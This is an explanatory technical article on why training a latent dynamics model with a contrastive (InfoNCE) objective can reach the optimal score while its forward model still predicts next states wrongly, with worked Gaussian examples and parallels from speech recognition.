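# Why maximising a contrastive predictive objective need not yield a faithful latent dynamics model

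## What are contrastive predictive objectives and latent dynamics models?

A latent dynamics model is a learned model of how a compressed description of an environment changes when an agent acts. Robots and game-playing agents use such models to try out actions in simulation before taking them. A contrastive predictive objective is one way to train the model. It rewards the model for identifying which situation and outcome belong together among unrelated samples. Researchers adopted these objectives because they let a model learn from camera images without generating images. However, because the score depends only on comparisons, a model can reach the best possible score and still predict the next state badly, so a robot using it would base its plans on false predictions.

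### A robot that sees only images

Suppose a robot arm whose only sensor is a camera has to push a block to a certain place on a table. The only description of the task is a photograph of the block already there. Each camera image consists of thousands of numbers, most of which describe the table and the wall behind it.

The robot first needs an encoder, E, which is a neural network that turns an image into a short vector called the latent. In a simple navigation task from *Predictive Coding for Locally-Linear Control* (Shu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), E reduces an image of 40 by 40 pixels to just two numbers. For a swinging pendulum, the paper's encoder turns two frames into three numbers. It needs two frames because one shows where the pendulum is but not how fast it is moving.

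The second thing is a forward model, F. It takes the current latent and the action taken, together called the context, and outputs a probability distribution over the next latent. This is often a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the predicted latent. Some recent models output only the prediction.

To predict more than one step ahead, the robot performs a rollout by feeding F its own outputs. F predicts the latent after the first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the next latent, and so on. Errors build up because each step after the first starts from a prediction that includes the previous step's error.

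To plan, the robot uses E to turn the photograph of the goal into a goal latent. The planner draws many random action sequences, rolls each one out with F, and measures how far the final predicted latent is from the goal latent. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 15-million-parameter model that learns from pixels alone on a single graphics card. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scales the scheme to 8 billion parameters and runs it on a real Franka arm with a single goal image, though the model also receives the arm's pose and uses a large grid of vectors as its latent rather than one short vector.

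Notice how much rests on F. While it compares candidate actions, the planner has no access to their real consequences, only to F's account of them. So it helps to have a name for what F ought to match. Suppose the arm could return to the same context over and over, photograph the result each time and encode the photograph. The latents it collected would form a distribution, and that distribution, which the real environment and the encoder produce together, is the true latent dynamics. A forward model that matches it is faithful. (Shu and colleagues write "consistent".)

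### The case against the decoder

The older way to train E and F adds a third network, a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. E encodes the present frame, F predicts the next latent, and the decoder turns that latent into an image, which training pushes towards the real next frame. If the image matches the real frame, the latent must have held the information needed to produce it.

Shu and colleagues objected to training with a decoder for two reasons. Predicting a whole image is much harder than predicting a few numbers, and the decoder is discarded after training, so the robot doesn't use it to plan. Going by the layer sizes they list for the navigation task, the decoder of PCC, the earlier method they set out to improve, has roughly 570,000 weights, while the forward model used for planning has about 600. Their own method, which has no decoder, trained 1.85 times as fast as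 PCC.

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) points out that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label that sorts it into one of 1,024 categories contains 10. A model that has to reproduce every detail spends most of its capacity on information that isn't in the label. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, where a pixel-level objective pushes the model to predict the position of each blade.

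In their robot experiments, planning took 4 minutes per action with Cosmos, a video-generation model, and 16 seconds with their latent model, even though the latent model considered ten times as many action sequences at each refinement step. The latent model also succeeded more often at picking up a cup and moving it (80% of trials versus 0%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating video, because the Cosmos model is also several times larger.

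*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) modifies Dreamer, a well-known agent that learns its latent dynamics with the help of a decoder. It replaces the image-reconstruction term with one that compares latents with encoded images, and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. Training time fell from 7.0 hours to 4.4. Scores stayed competitive on standard tasks and were much better on tasks where the important object covers only a few pixels, presumably because such an object contributes almost nothing to a reconstruction error that the background dominates. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) also reports a model without reconstruction that matches Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game. Decoders do work, and the argument against them is mostly that they slow training and can miss small but important objects.

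Removing the decoder, however, allows a failure called collapse. If training only pushes F's prediction towards the next latent, E can map every image to the same vector and F can predict that vector perfectly, without either learning anything. The decoder prevented this because the next frame can't be reconstructed from a constant. Without it, training needs another way to ensure that the latents carry information.

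### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For a context and a next latent, it is based on the ratio of the next latent's probability given the context to its probability when the context is unknown. The mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio over all pairs of context and next latent, weighted by how often each pair occurs. If the two are independent, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is 0. If the next latent is equally likely to be any of eight values and the context determines which one, the ratio is always 8 and the mutual information is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

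A collapsed encoder correctly scores zero here. Shu and colleagues also proved the stronger result that, if the current and next images can be matched only through their latents, the error of the best possible prediction of the next image is at most the mutual information lost in encoding. This loss is the mutual information between the raw images (and action) minus that between the latents (and action). The environment fixes the first term, so one can train E by raising the second, without a decoder. This result concerns E and does not yet show whether F predicts well.

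### The contrastive score

We cannot compute the mutual information of a robot's latents directly, because the probabilities in the definition are unknown. Van den Oord and colleagues proposed a substitute, InfoNCE, which needs only samples and trains the model on a matching test. They designed it to learn useful features from speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments, and it worked well. For example, a linear classifier using the speech features identified the correct speaker out of 251 with 97.4% accuracy.

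The test goes as follows. Collect K transitions from the data. Transition i has a context $c_i$ and a next latent $z'_i$. A function called the critic, written $f(z', c)$, scores how well a next latent fits a context. The contrastive score is the average, over many such sets of K, of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{\exp f(z'_i, c_i)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp f(z'_i, c_j)}$$

A higher value of the objective is better. The numerator is the critic's value for a true pair, which the exponential makes positive. The denominator holds the next latent fixed and averages the critic's values over K contexts, made up of the true one and K − 1 negatives. Shu and colleagues used this arrangement, while van den Oord and colleagues held the context fixed and drew negative next latents.

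Here is the calculation for K = 4, with invented values of exp f. The value for the true pair is in bold.

| Next latent | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Share of the true context | ln (4 × share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **6** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 | **8** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | **2** | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0 |

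The last column uses the share because dividing by a row's average is the same as dividing by its sum and multiplying by 4. The contrastive score for this set is the mean of the last column, 0.68 nats. In the fourth row, the true context's share is a quarter, which is what guessing at random among four would give, so the value in the last column is zero. A share below a quarter would give a negative value.

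The table also shows why the score has a ceiling. The true context's value is one of the positive numbers in its row, so its share of the row's total can't exceed 1. The quantity inside the logarithm is K times that share, so no row can score above ln K, which is 1.39 nats for K = 4. Shu and colleagues trained in batches of 256, which limits the score to ln 256, or 5.55 nats.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that the contrastive score never exceeds the true mutual information, whatever critic is used. The original derivation had relied on an approximation. Raising the score therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the information the latents carry. But the score also cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of samples in each set, so the bound becomes loose when the true information is above that ceiling. If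 the true figure were 8 nats, the score could reach it only with sets of nearly 3,000 samples or more.

### The likelihood term

There is a more direct way to train F, which is to reward it for giving high probability to what happened. The likelihood term is the average of

$$\ln F(z'_i \mid c_i)$$

over the transitions in the data. There are no negatives. For a latent that is a single number and a Gaussian F of width 1, the arithmetic is short. If F centres its bell curve on 1.0 and the next latent turns out to be 1.5, the term is −1.04. If F centres it on 4.0 instead, the term drops to −4.04. An error in the prediction costs something whether or not any other context would have fitted worse.

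If the Gaussian's width is fixed, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising the squared distance between the predicted and actual latents, which is how Maes and colleagues train their forward model. Zholus and colleagues minimise the absolute distance instead, which is equivalent to replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak.

The likelihood term measures F's accuracy, but training F and the encoder E on it alone encourages collapse. The term rises without limit as E shrinks all the latents towards one point and F narrows its bell curve around that point. The contrastive score does not reward a collapsed encoder. This is a good reason to train E with it, but doesn't settle whether it is also a good way to train F.

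Some current work separates contrastive learning from learning the dynamics. Lee, Suh and Lee (2026), in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*, add an InfoNCE-type term to the model of Maes and colleagues. The term measures how well a separate scoring network can pick out the action the robot took from among plausible alternatives. It shapes the encoder, while the forward model still learns from squared error. The average success rate across five visual control tasks and two planners rose from 51.5% to 60.8%.

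### Using the forward model as the critic

The contrastive score needs a critic, and the formula doesn't restrict its form. Van den Oord and colleagues used a simple one, which multiplies the next latent, a learned matrix and a summary of the past to produce a number rather than a probability distribution over the future.

Shu and colleagues made a different choice in 2020. Their method, PC3 (for predictive coding, consistency and curvature), uses the forward model itself as the critic:

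$$\exp f(z', c) = F(z' \mid c)$$

Each entry in the table above is then the probability density that F assigns to a next latent given a context. Training to raise the contrastive score adjusts E and F together.

The matching test needs a function that scores how well a context and a next latent fit together, and a forward model already is one. This is appealing because, unlike with a decoder, there is no extra network to build and then discard.

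The other, theoretical attraction is that the true conditional distribution is an optimal critic for this score, as Poole and colleagues note. Suppose the true latent dynamics give the first next latent in the table a density of 6 under context 1, and of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 under the other three. If all four contexts were equally likely beforehand to be its source, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it came from context 1 is 6 divided by 8, which is the share in the table. A critic built from the true dynamics always gives the correct probabilities, and no critic can score better on average.

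So the true dynamics get the best available score, and F can match them. Maximising the contrastive score guarantees a faithful F only if no other forward model scores as well, which would make the true latent dynamics the only optimal critic. Shu and colleagues write that it is "tempting to believe" that maximising the score is enough.

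## What does a contrastive objective reward?

A contrastive objective rewards a critic for giving the right odds when the true pair of context and next latent is mixed with mismatched pairs. Many different critics give the same odds, so the true latent dynamics are not the only optimal critic. How far optimal critics can differ depends on which half of the pair is held fixed. When the next latent is fixed and the negatives are contexts, an optimal critic's score can differ from the true transition probability by any factor that depends only on the next latent. If the context is fixed instead, the factor can depend only on the context, but the score is also divided by how common the next latent is in the data.

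### Every optimal critic gives the same odds

As in the previous section, Bayes' rule turns the true latent dynamics into the correct probability $\beta_i$ that candidate i in a row is the true one. If the critic gives candidate i a share $s_i$ of the row's total, the row contributes, on average,

$$\ln K + \sum_i \beta_i \ln s_i$$

to the contrastive score. This is largest when every share equals the correct probability. For example, if the correct probabilities for two candidates are 0.75 and 0.25, the sum is −0.56 for a critic that answers 0.75 and 0.25. It falls to −0.65 for an overconfident critic that answers 0.9 and 0.1, and to −0.69 for one that answers 0.5 and 0.5.

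Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved that an objective of this kind is an average of such sums over all the sets that training could draw. (They were studying language models, where the context is the preceding text and the outcome is the next word.) So a critic is optimal exactly when its shares are correct in every set that can occur. We can find all the optimal critics by working out the correct probabilities and then identifying the functions that produce them.

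### Negative contexts

In the arrangement that Shu and colleagues chose for PC3, the test fixes one next latent z′ and offers K contexts, one of which led to it. Write p(z′ | c) for the true latent dynamics and p(c) for how often a context occurs in the data. If context i is the source, the probability density of the whole set is

$$p(z' \mid c_i)\, p(c_1)\, p(c_2) \cdots p(c_K)$$

The product of the p(c) terms is the same whichever context is the source, so it cancels when we compare the K possibilities:

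$$\beta_i = \frac{p(z' \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(z' \mid c_j)}$$

A critic with exp f(z′, c) = p(z′ | c) gives these shares. Now multiply that critic by any positive function a(z′) of the next latent:

$$\frac{a(z')\,p(z' \mid c_i)}{\sum_j a(z')\,p(z' \mid c_j)} = \frac{p(z' \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(z' \mid c_j)}$$

Every term in the fraction contains the same next latent, so a(z′) cancels and the score does not change.

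No other change to the critic has this property. If two critics give the same shares in every set, then for any next latent and any two contexts they agree on how many times better the first context fits than the second. One critic must therefore equal the other times a number that can vary only with the next latent. In logarithms, the optimal critics are

$$f(z', c) = \ln p(z' \mid c) + \text{any function of } z'$$

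which is also the form that Poole and colleagues give.

For example, the first next latent in the previous section's table had densities of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 under the four contexts. Suppose F assigns it 0.06, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 instead. The true context's share is still 0.06/0.08 = 0.75, and the row still contributes 1.10 nats. But F now assigns the latent that occurred a hundredth of its correct density, so the likelihood term for that transition falls from 1.79 to −2.81.

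F is a probability distribution, so for each context its density must integrate to 1 over all possible next latents. This restricts a(z′) but does not force it to be 1. F can put the remaining probability on latents that the encoder never produces, because the test evaluates F only at next latents that occur in the data.

With a very large number of negative contexts, there is a simple expression for what the score leaves out. The average in the denominator approaches $\bar F(z')$, the density that F gives to z′ when we average over all contexts. For any transition,

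$$\ln F(z' \mid c) = \ln \frac{F(z' \mid c)}{\bar F(z')} + \ln \bar F(z')$$

Averaged over the data, the left side is the likelihood term and the first term on the right is the contrastive score. The last term measures how much probability F assigns, over all contexts together, to the next latents that occur. The contrastive score omits this term. Dividing the first row by 100 lowers only the last term, by ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

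### Negative next latents

Van den Oord and colleagues set the test the other way round. It fixes the context and offers K next latents. One comes from the true latent dynamics, and the other K − 1 come from a distribution q, usually that of all next latents in the data. If candidate i is the true one, its density is p(z′ᵢ | c) and each of the others has density q. Dividing every possibility by the product of all K values of q leaves

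$$\beta_i = \frac{p(z'_i \mid c)/q(z'_i)}{\sum_j p(z'_j \mid c)/q(z'_j)}$$

This time every term in the fraction has the same context, so a factor b(c) cancels, and the optimal critics are

$$\exp f(z', c) = b(c)\,\frac{p(z' \mid c)}{q(z')}$$

The optimal critic is a ratio that measures how much more likely the next latent is in this context than in general. K does not appear in this ratio, so adding negatives raises the maximum score without changing which critics are optimal.

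In an invented example with three possible next latents, a robot gently pushes a block. In most of the data, the arm is far from the block, so the block usually doesn't move.

| What the block does | True probability p | Frequency in the data q | Ratio p/q | Ratio scaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.12 |
| Slides | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.67 | 0.50 |
| Tips over | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.38 |

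After this push, the block most often stays put, and it is one fifth as likely to tip over. Anyone who read the ratios as probabilities would expect it to slide, and would think it three times as likely to tip over as to stay put.

The ratios still give the right answer to the matching test. Suppose the test offers two candidates, a latent in which the block stayed put and one in which it slid. The probability that the first is the true one and the second a negative is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The probability of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The odds are therefore more than four to one that the block slid, because "stays put" turns up so often as a negative.

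In this arrangement, a faithful forward model used directly as the critic would do badly. With two candidates per set, a critic equal to the ratio scores 0.10 nats on average in this context. A critic equal to the true probabilities scores −0.11, below the zero scored by a critic that gives everything the same value. PC3 uses negative contexts instead, which makes the true latent dynamics one of the optimal critics. They generally aren't when the negatives are next latents.

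*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic gets the best possible score in this arrangement only if it is proportional to the ratio. It also shows that the best possible score is lower than the simple ceiling suggests. If the true mutual information is 1.39 nats (ln 4), no critic can score above 0.83 with sets of 4, or above 1.34 with sets of 64. So a critic that scores below the true mutual information may have no room to improve.

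The same paper shows how to remove the unknown factor b(c). Some of the sets contain only negatives, and the model can answer "none of these". The share of candidate i becomes

$$\frac{\exp f(z'_i, c)}{\nu + \sum_j \exp f(z'_j, c)}$$

where ν is a fixed positive number that sets how often such sets appear. Multiplying all the critic's values by 10 now changes the shares, because ν stays as it was, and the only optimal critic is the ratio itself. This made estimates of mutual information much more accurate. It did not improve the learned representations when Ryu and colleagues tested them on other tasks, so for that purpose the unknown factor seems to do little harm. The critic still estimates a ratio, however, and turning the ratio into a probability requires q.

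### Maximum likelihood for a different model

*InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder* (Aitchison and Ganev, 2021) showed that contrastive training with negative next latents is a form of maximum likelihood. But the critic is not the model whose likelihood this training maximises.

As the number of negatives grows without limit, the average in the denominator of the score approaches

$$Z(c) = \text{the average of } \exp f(z', c) \text{ over next latents drawn from } q$$

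and the score becomes the average of f(z′, c) − ln Z(c) over the true pairs. Now use the critic to build a probability distribution:

$$P(z' \mid c) = \frac{q(z')\,\exp f(z', c)}{Z(c)}$$

This model starts from the next latents in the data, with their usual frequencies, and uses the critic to raise or lower each one according to the context. Dividing by Z(c) makes the total 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

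$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \ln P(z' \mid c) \;-\; \text{average of } \ln q(z')$$

The first average is a likelihood term with P in place of F, and the critic does not affect the second average. So for a fixed encoder, the highest-scoring critic is the one that gives P the highest likelihood. Aitchison and Ganev's own result also covers an encoder that changes during training. The score then equals, up to a constant, the log-probability that a complete generative model assigns to pairs of images. Bayes' rule defines this model's decoder implicitly, so no explicit decoder is needed.

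In the block example, multiplying the ratios by q recovers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so P is faithful even though the critic alone ranks the wrong outcome first.

But P is an awkward forward model for a robot. P is zero wherever q is zero, so it can only produce next latents found in the data. Sampling from it would require keeping a large store of encoded images and picking from them with weights given by the critic. The forward model in a rollout has to compute its predictions directly, without using q.

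Aitchison and Ganev also split the score into two parts. The split uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. With unlimited negatives,

$$\text{score} = \text{mutual information} - \text{average KL divergence from } p(\cdot \mid c) \text{ to } P(\cdot \mid c)$$

Training can raise the score by improving the encoder, so that the latents share more information, or by improving the critic, so that P comes closer to the true latent dynamics. The objective penalises inaccuracy in P. If F serves as the critic, P is proportional to q × F, so F itself can be far from the true dynamics without lowering the score.

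This explains why the true probabilities scored so badly as a critic. Multiplying them by q double-counts how common "stays put" is, so P becomes 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01. The KL divergence of P from the true probabilities is 0.40 nats. The context contributes only 0.23 nats to the mutual information, so with unlimited negatives the score is about −0.18.

Aitchison and Ganev argue that likelihood explains the success of InfoNCE better than mutual information does. In practice, people restrict the critic to a simple form. The score can then stay below the mutual information even with unlimited negatives, but it still equals the likelihood of P. Thinking about P also helps in choosing the critic's form. In their test on videos of moving balls, a Gaussian critic succeeded where the usual one failed. The argument is a convincing account of how encoders learn, but it gives no reason to trust a forward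 model trained as a critic and then used without q.

### When ranking recovers the probabilities

If q is known, there is a way to make the critic's forward model faithful, which is to build the division by q into the critic:

$$\exp f(z', c) = \frac{F(z' \mid c)}{q(z')}$$

The optimal critic is b(c) p(z′ | c)/q(z′), so q cancels and the optimal F is b(c) p(z′ | c). Since F and p both sum to 1 for each context, b(c) must be 1, which makes F faithful. In the example, F would be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

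The same requirement that F total 1 doesn't correct a forward model trained with negative contexts, because the unknown factor a(z′) varies across next latents within the same context. Rescaling the whole distribution cannot remove that variation.

Ma and Collins analysed this corrected version, which they call the ranking objective, and proved that it is consistent: as the amount of data grows, the estimated conditional distribution converges to the true one. Their theorem requires that

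- the possible contexts and outcomes form finite sets, and each of them has a positive probability of occurring;
- the training examples are independent draws from one distribution;
- the negatives come from a known distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability;
- some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true conditional distribution exactly;
- the model's scores change continuously with its parameters, and the best settings lie inside a closed and bounded region.

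One negative per example is enough, given sufficient data, though more negatives make better use of a limited dataset. In one test, a small language model was trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Ordinary maximum likelihood gave a perplexity of 111.5 (lower is better), while the ranking objective gave 113.8 with 200 negatives and 110.6 with 1,600.

A closely related objective classifies each candidate separately as true or negative, rather than comparing the candidates with one another. To be consistent, it needs the stronger assumption that the model's scores have the same normalising constant in every context. Ma and Collins give a counterexample with two contexts and two outcomes, where the true odds in the first context are 1 to 3 but the estimated odds converge to 3 to 7 as the data grows.

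Several of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet for a robot's latents. Words form a finite set, so one can count how often each occurs, but latents are continuous vectors, so q is a density that has to be estimated, and it changes whenever training changes the encoder. The condition on the model can also fail. If a push sometimes tips the block left and sometimes right, the next latents may form two separate clusters, which a single Gaussian cannot reproduce.

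### The same objective in speech recognition

Engineers were training probability models to discriminate long before InfoNCE. In the 1980s, speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, which assign a probability to a sequence of sounds given a sequence of words. The standard way to fit them was maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of the recorded sounds given the words the speaker said. Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1986) instead chose the parameters that maximise the mutual information between the sounds and the words, and compared the two methods in *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition*.

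Leaving out a scaling exponent, the objective, as *GMM-Free Flat Start Sequence-Discriminative DNN Training* (2016) gives it, adds up the following quantity over the recordings:

$$\ln \frac{p(\text{sounds} \mid \text{correct words})\;p(\text{correct words})}{\sum_{\text{words}} p(\text{sounds} \mid \text{words})\;p(\text{words})}$$

This is very close to PC3's contrastive score. The sounds correspond to the next latent, the words to the context, and the hidden Markov model to F. The sum runs over rival transcripts, which are the negative contexts. The probabilities p(words) weight these transcripts, much as sampling weights contexts in PC3 by making common ones appear more often among the negatives.

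The optimal model is not unique here either, because any function of the sounds that multiplies p(sounds | words) cancels in the objective. A model that maximises this objective may therefore describe speech poorly, and would be a bad choice for generating it.

Speech engineers had a good reason to accept this. Maximum likelihood is the best method if the model is the right type and there is plenty of data, but real speech does not come from a hidden Markov model. Since the model can't be right about everything, it makes sense to fit it to what distinguishes one transcript from another.

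It was also harmless, because a recogniser uses the model in the same direction as training. It looks for the words that best fit a fixed recording, so a factor that depends only on the sounds cancels again. A planner uses F in the opposite direction, to predict the next latent from a fixed context, so a factor that depends on the next latent changes the answer.

Speech recognition also has a counterpart to negative next latents. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relation between Internal Language Model and Sequence Discriminative Training*, studied neural networks that output the probability of a transcript given a recording. During training, they multiplied this by the probability of the transcript under a separate language model, rescaled the products over rival transcripts, and rewarded a high value for the correct one. They showed that, apart from scaling exponents, the optimal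 network satisfies

$$\text{network's output} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{true probability of the transcript given the recording}}{\text{probability of the transcript under the language model}}$$

This is the ratio p/q again, with the language model as q. On its own, such a network would give too little weight to common phrases, just as the ratios in the example do to "stays put".

The experiments supported this. A network trained by ordinary maximum likelihood learns a bias towards common phrases, so adding a language model counts that bias twice. On the harder LibriSpeech test set, such a network with a language model got 4.9% of words wrong, which fell to 4.3% when Yang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the network's own bias. After discriminative training, the error was 4.3% without the subtraction, and subtracting did not reduce it further.

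The missing factor is harmless in speech recognition because the recogniser multiplies the language model back in at run time. Ratios may also be enough for a planner that only ranks actions, but a planner that performs rollouts feeds F's output back into F without restoring q.

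## How can a forward model reach the best score and still predict wrongly?

A forward model reaches the best score on the matching test if it gives the right odds between contexts, even if it predicts the wrong next latent. For example, if its bell curves are too wide, placing their centres too far apart can keep the odds right, but the predictions are then wrong by whatever factor the width requires. A more flexible model can also put part of its probability on latents that never occur. If the critic is a dot product instead of a probability density, the prediction may not be in the same units as the latents.

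### A world with two transitions

Shu and colleagues constructed a small example in which the state is a single number and the encoder leaves it unchanged. The data contain two equally common transitions. In one, the state, action and next state are all 1. In the other, all three are −1. A faithful F would therefore predict 1 after 1 and −1 after −1, with certainty.

F is a Gaussian of width σ. It is centred on η when the current latent is positive and on −η when it is negative, so the correct value of η is 1. Training can adjust both η and σ.

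Suppose the next latent is 1 and the test offers one true and one false context. The prediction from the true context misses by η − 1, and the one from the false context misses by η + 1. A Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−miss²/2σ²), so the true context's share is

$$\frac{\exp\left(-\frac{(\eta-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}{\exp\left(-\frac{(\eta-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)+\exp\left(-\frac{(\eta+1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2\eta/\sigma^2)}$$

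The simplification works because (η + 1)² − (η − 1)² = 4η. By symmetry, the share is the same when the next latent is −1. The contrastive score is the logarithm of twice the share:

$$\text{score} = \ln 2 - \ln\left(1+\exp(-2\eta/\sigma^2)\right)$$

(The paper's version of this formula omits the minus signs that belong in the exponents of a Gaussian density.) With σ fixed at 1, the score and the likelihood term are as follows.

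| η (correct value 1) | Contrastive score | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.566 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 0.675 | −1.42 |
| 3 | 0.691 | −2.92 |
| 5 | 0.693 | −8.92 |
| 10 | 0.693 | −41.42 |

The score rises towards its ceiling of ln 2 (about 0.693) as the prediction gets worse. With η = 10, for example, F predicts 10 when the next latent is 1, yet it scores higher than an F of the same width that predicts correctly.

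The score depends on η and σ only through η/σ². An F with η = 5 and σ = 1 has the same score as one with η = 1 and σ = 0.45, or one with η = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, but their likelihood terms are −8.92, −0.11 and −43.7 respectively. F's predictions can therefore be far too large or close to zero without changing the score. Keeping η at 1 and shrinking σ towards zero maximises the score and leads to the true dynamics. Keeping σ fixed and letting η grow without limit also maximises the score, but F then becomes what Shu and colleagues call "an arbitrarily poor predictor".

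Gradient training does not reliably choose the first way. At η = 1 and σ = 1, the slope of the score with respect to η is 0.24, so training moves F away from the correct prediction. At η = 5 the slope is still positive but only 0.00009, so training does not bring F back. The likelihood term has a slope of −4 there, which would reduce η quickly. If training starts at η = σ = 1 and adjusts both together in very small steps, η² + σ²/2 stays constant. As σ shrinks towards zero, η approaches 1.22, and F's distribution narrows around a prediction that is 22% too large.

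The calculation used one true and one false context. If the two transitions in each set are independent draws from the data, as they are in PC3, they are the same transition half the time. Both contexts then fit equally well and the row contributes zero, which halves every score in the table. The ceiling becomes 0.347, and a larger η still scores higher.

Shu and colleagues suggest that the possibility of such errors may explain why Nachum and colleagues (2018), who had also obtained a forward model from contrastive training, did not plan with it. In PC3's pendulum experiments, forward models trained on the contrastive score alone predicted badly.

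### Wide distributions need exaggerated predictions

The example has no noise and only two outcomes, so the problem may be an artefact of such an extreme case. We can answer whether it is for Gaussian dynamics in general.

Let the true next latent be Gaussian, with a mean m that depends on the context and a variance s² that doesn't. Let F be Gaussian too, with mean μ and variance σ². The latents can have any number of coordinates, and the variance is the same in each. The negatives are contexts, so F gets the best possible score exactly when ln F and the logarithm of the true density differ only by a function of the next latent. Expanding the squares gives

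$$\ln F(z' \mid c) - \ln p(z' \mid c) = z' \cdot \left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2} - \frac{m}{s^2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|\mu|^2}{\sigma^2} - \frac{|m|^2}{s^2}\right) + \text{terms without } c$$

Here |μ| is the length of the vector μ, and the dot product z′ · μ multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The context enters only through μ and m. For the difference to be the same in every context, whatever the next latent, two things must hold:

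- μ/σ² − m/s² is the same vector in every context;
- |μ|²/σ² − |m|²/s² is the same number in every context.

The true dynamics, with μ = m and σ = s, satisfy both. But suppose that the true means all have the same length. Then

$$\mu = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\, m$$

also satisfies both, for any σ. The first difference is zero, and in the second neither term varies with the context. If F's variance is four times too large, it gets the best possible score by predicting latents four times too far from the origin.

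A wide bell curve changes slowly, so two wide curves at the correct centres give nearly equal densities, and the odds between them are close to even. Moving the centres apart moves the odds further from even. When the predictions all have the same length, the log odds between two contexts are z′ · (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ², so multiplying the variance and the predictions by the same number does not change the log odds.

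In the next table, the true means are 1 and −1, and the true width s is 0.1. Every row has exactly the same contrastive score.

| Width σ of F | Predictions | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±0.25 | −112 |
| 0.1 (correct) | ±1 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | ±4 | −112 |
| 0.5 | ±25 | −1,152 |
| 1 | ±100 | −4,901 |

In the last row, F predicts 100 when the next latent is about 1, yet its odds are exactly right, even for the rare next latents far from their mean. PC3's example is the limit of this family as s goes to zero. The true odds become infinite in that limit, so an F with a fixed width can match them only if its predictions go to infinity.

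If the programmer fixes σ instead of training it, the best score requires these errors. When the true means are 1 and −1 and σ is fixed at 1, only predictions of ±100 achieve the best score. An F that predicts correctly would score lower because its curves are too wide.

Means of equal length also arise in practice. For example, a natural way to describe the angle of a turntable is with two coordinates that trace a circle, so that 359 degrees is close to 0. If the true means lie on a circle of radius 1 and F is twice as wide as the true distribution, F can reach the best score with predictions on a circle of radius 4. The predicted angle would be right, but the second step of a rollout would start from a point four times as far out as any latent in the training data, and the score does not depend on what F predicts from there.

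A similar exaggeration occurs when the negatives are next latents. *Identify then Realize* (2026), a method for learning physical dynamics from partial observations, scores each candidate by its squared distance from the prediction, divided by a temperature and a variance. The gradient of the contrastive loss does not change that variance. To see the effect of such a critic, suppose the next latents in the whole dataset form a Gaussian centred on zero with variance w². With a very large number of negatives, the score is highest when

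$$\mu = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{w^2}\right) m$$

where σ² is the variance implied by the critic. The negatives cluster around zero, so moving the prediction a little further out lowers their values by more than it lowers the true candidate's. If σ is half of w, the best predictions are 25% too large, and if it is a tenth, they are 1% too large. This error is much milder than the one in the table, and a narrow critic nearly removes it. It does not, however, depend on the means having equal lengths.

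### How varied the data must be

With negative contexts, varied data can rule out the exaggerated predictions. Call the constant vector in the first condition v. Solving that condition for μ and substituting the result into the second gives

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}-1\right)\frac{|m|^2}{s^2} + 2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\; v\cdot m = \text{constant}$$

This equation restricts the true means to a sphere if σ differs from s, and to a plane if σ = s but v isn't zero. In the second case, F's predictions can all shift by the same amount at right angles to the plane. The means can be anywhere only if σ = s and v = 0, which makes F the true dynamics.

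A wrong Gaussian F can score as well as the true dynamics only if all the true means lie on one sphere or one plane. The sphere need not be centred on the origin. For example, true means of 0 and 2 allow the same exaggeration around 1. If the means fill an open region, however small, the true dynamics are the only Gaussian model with the best score.

When the latent is a single number, a "sphere" is a pair of points, so three different true means are enough to rule out every wrong Gaussian F. PC3's example depends on having only two true means.

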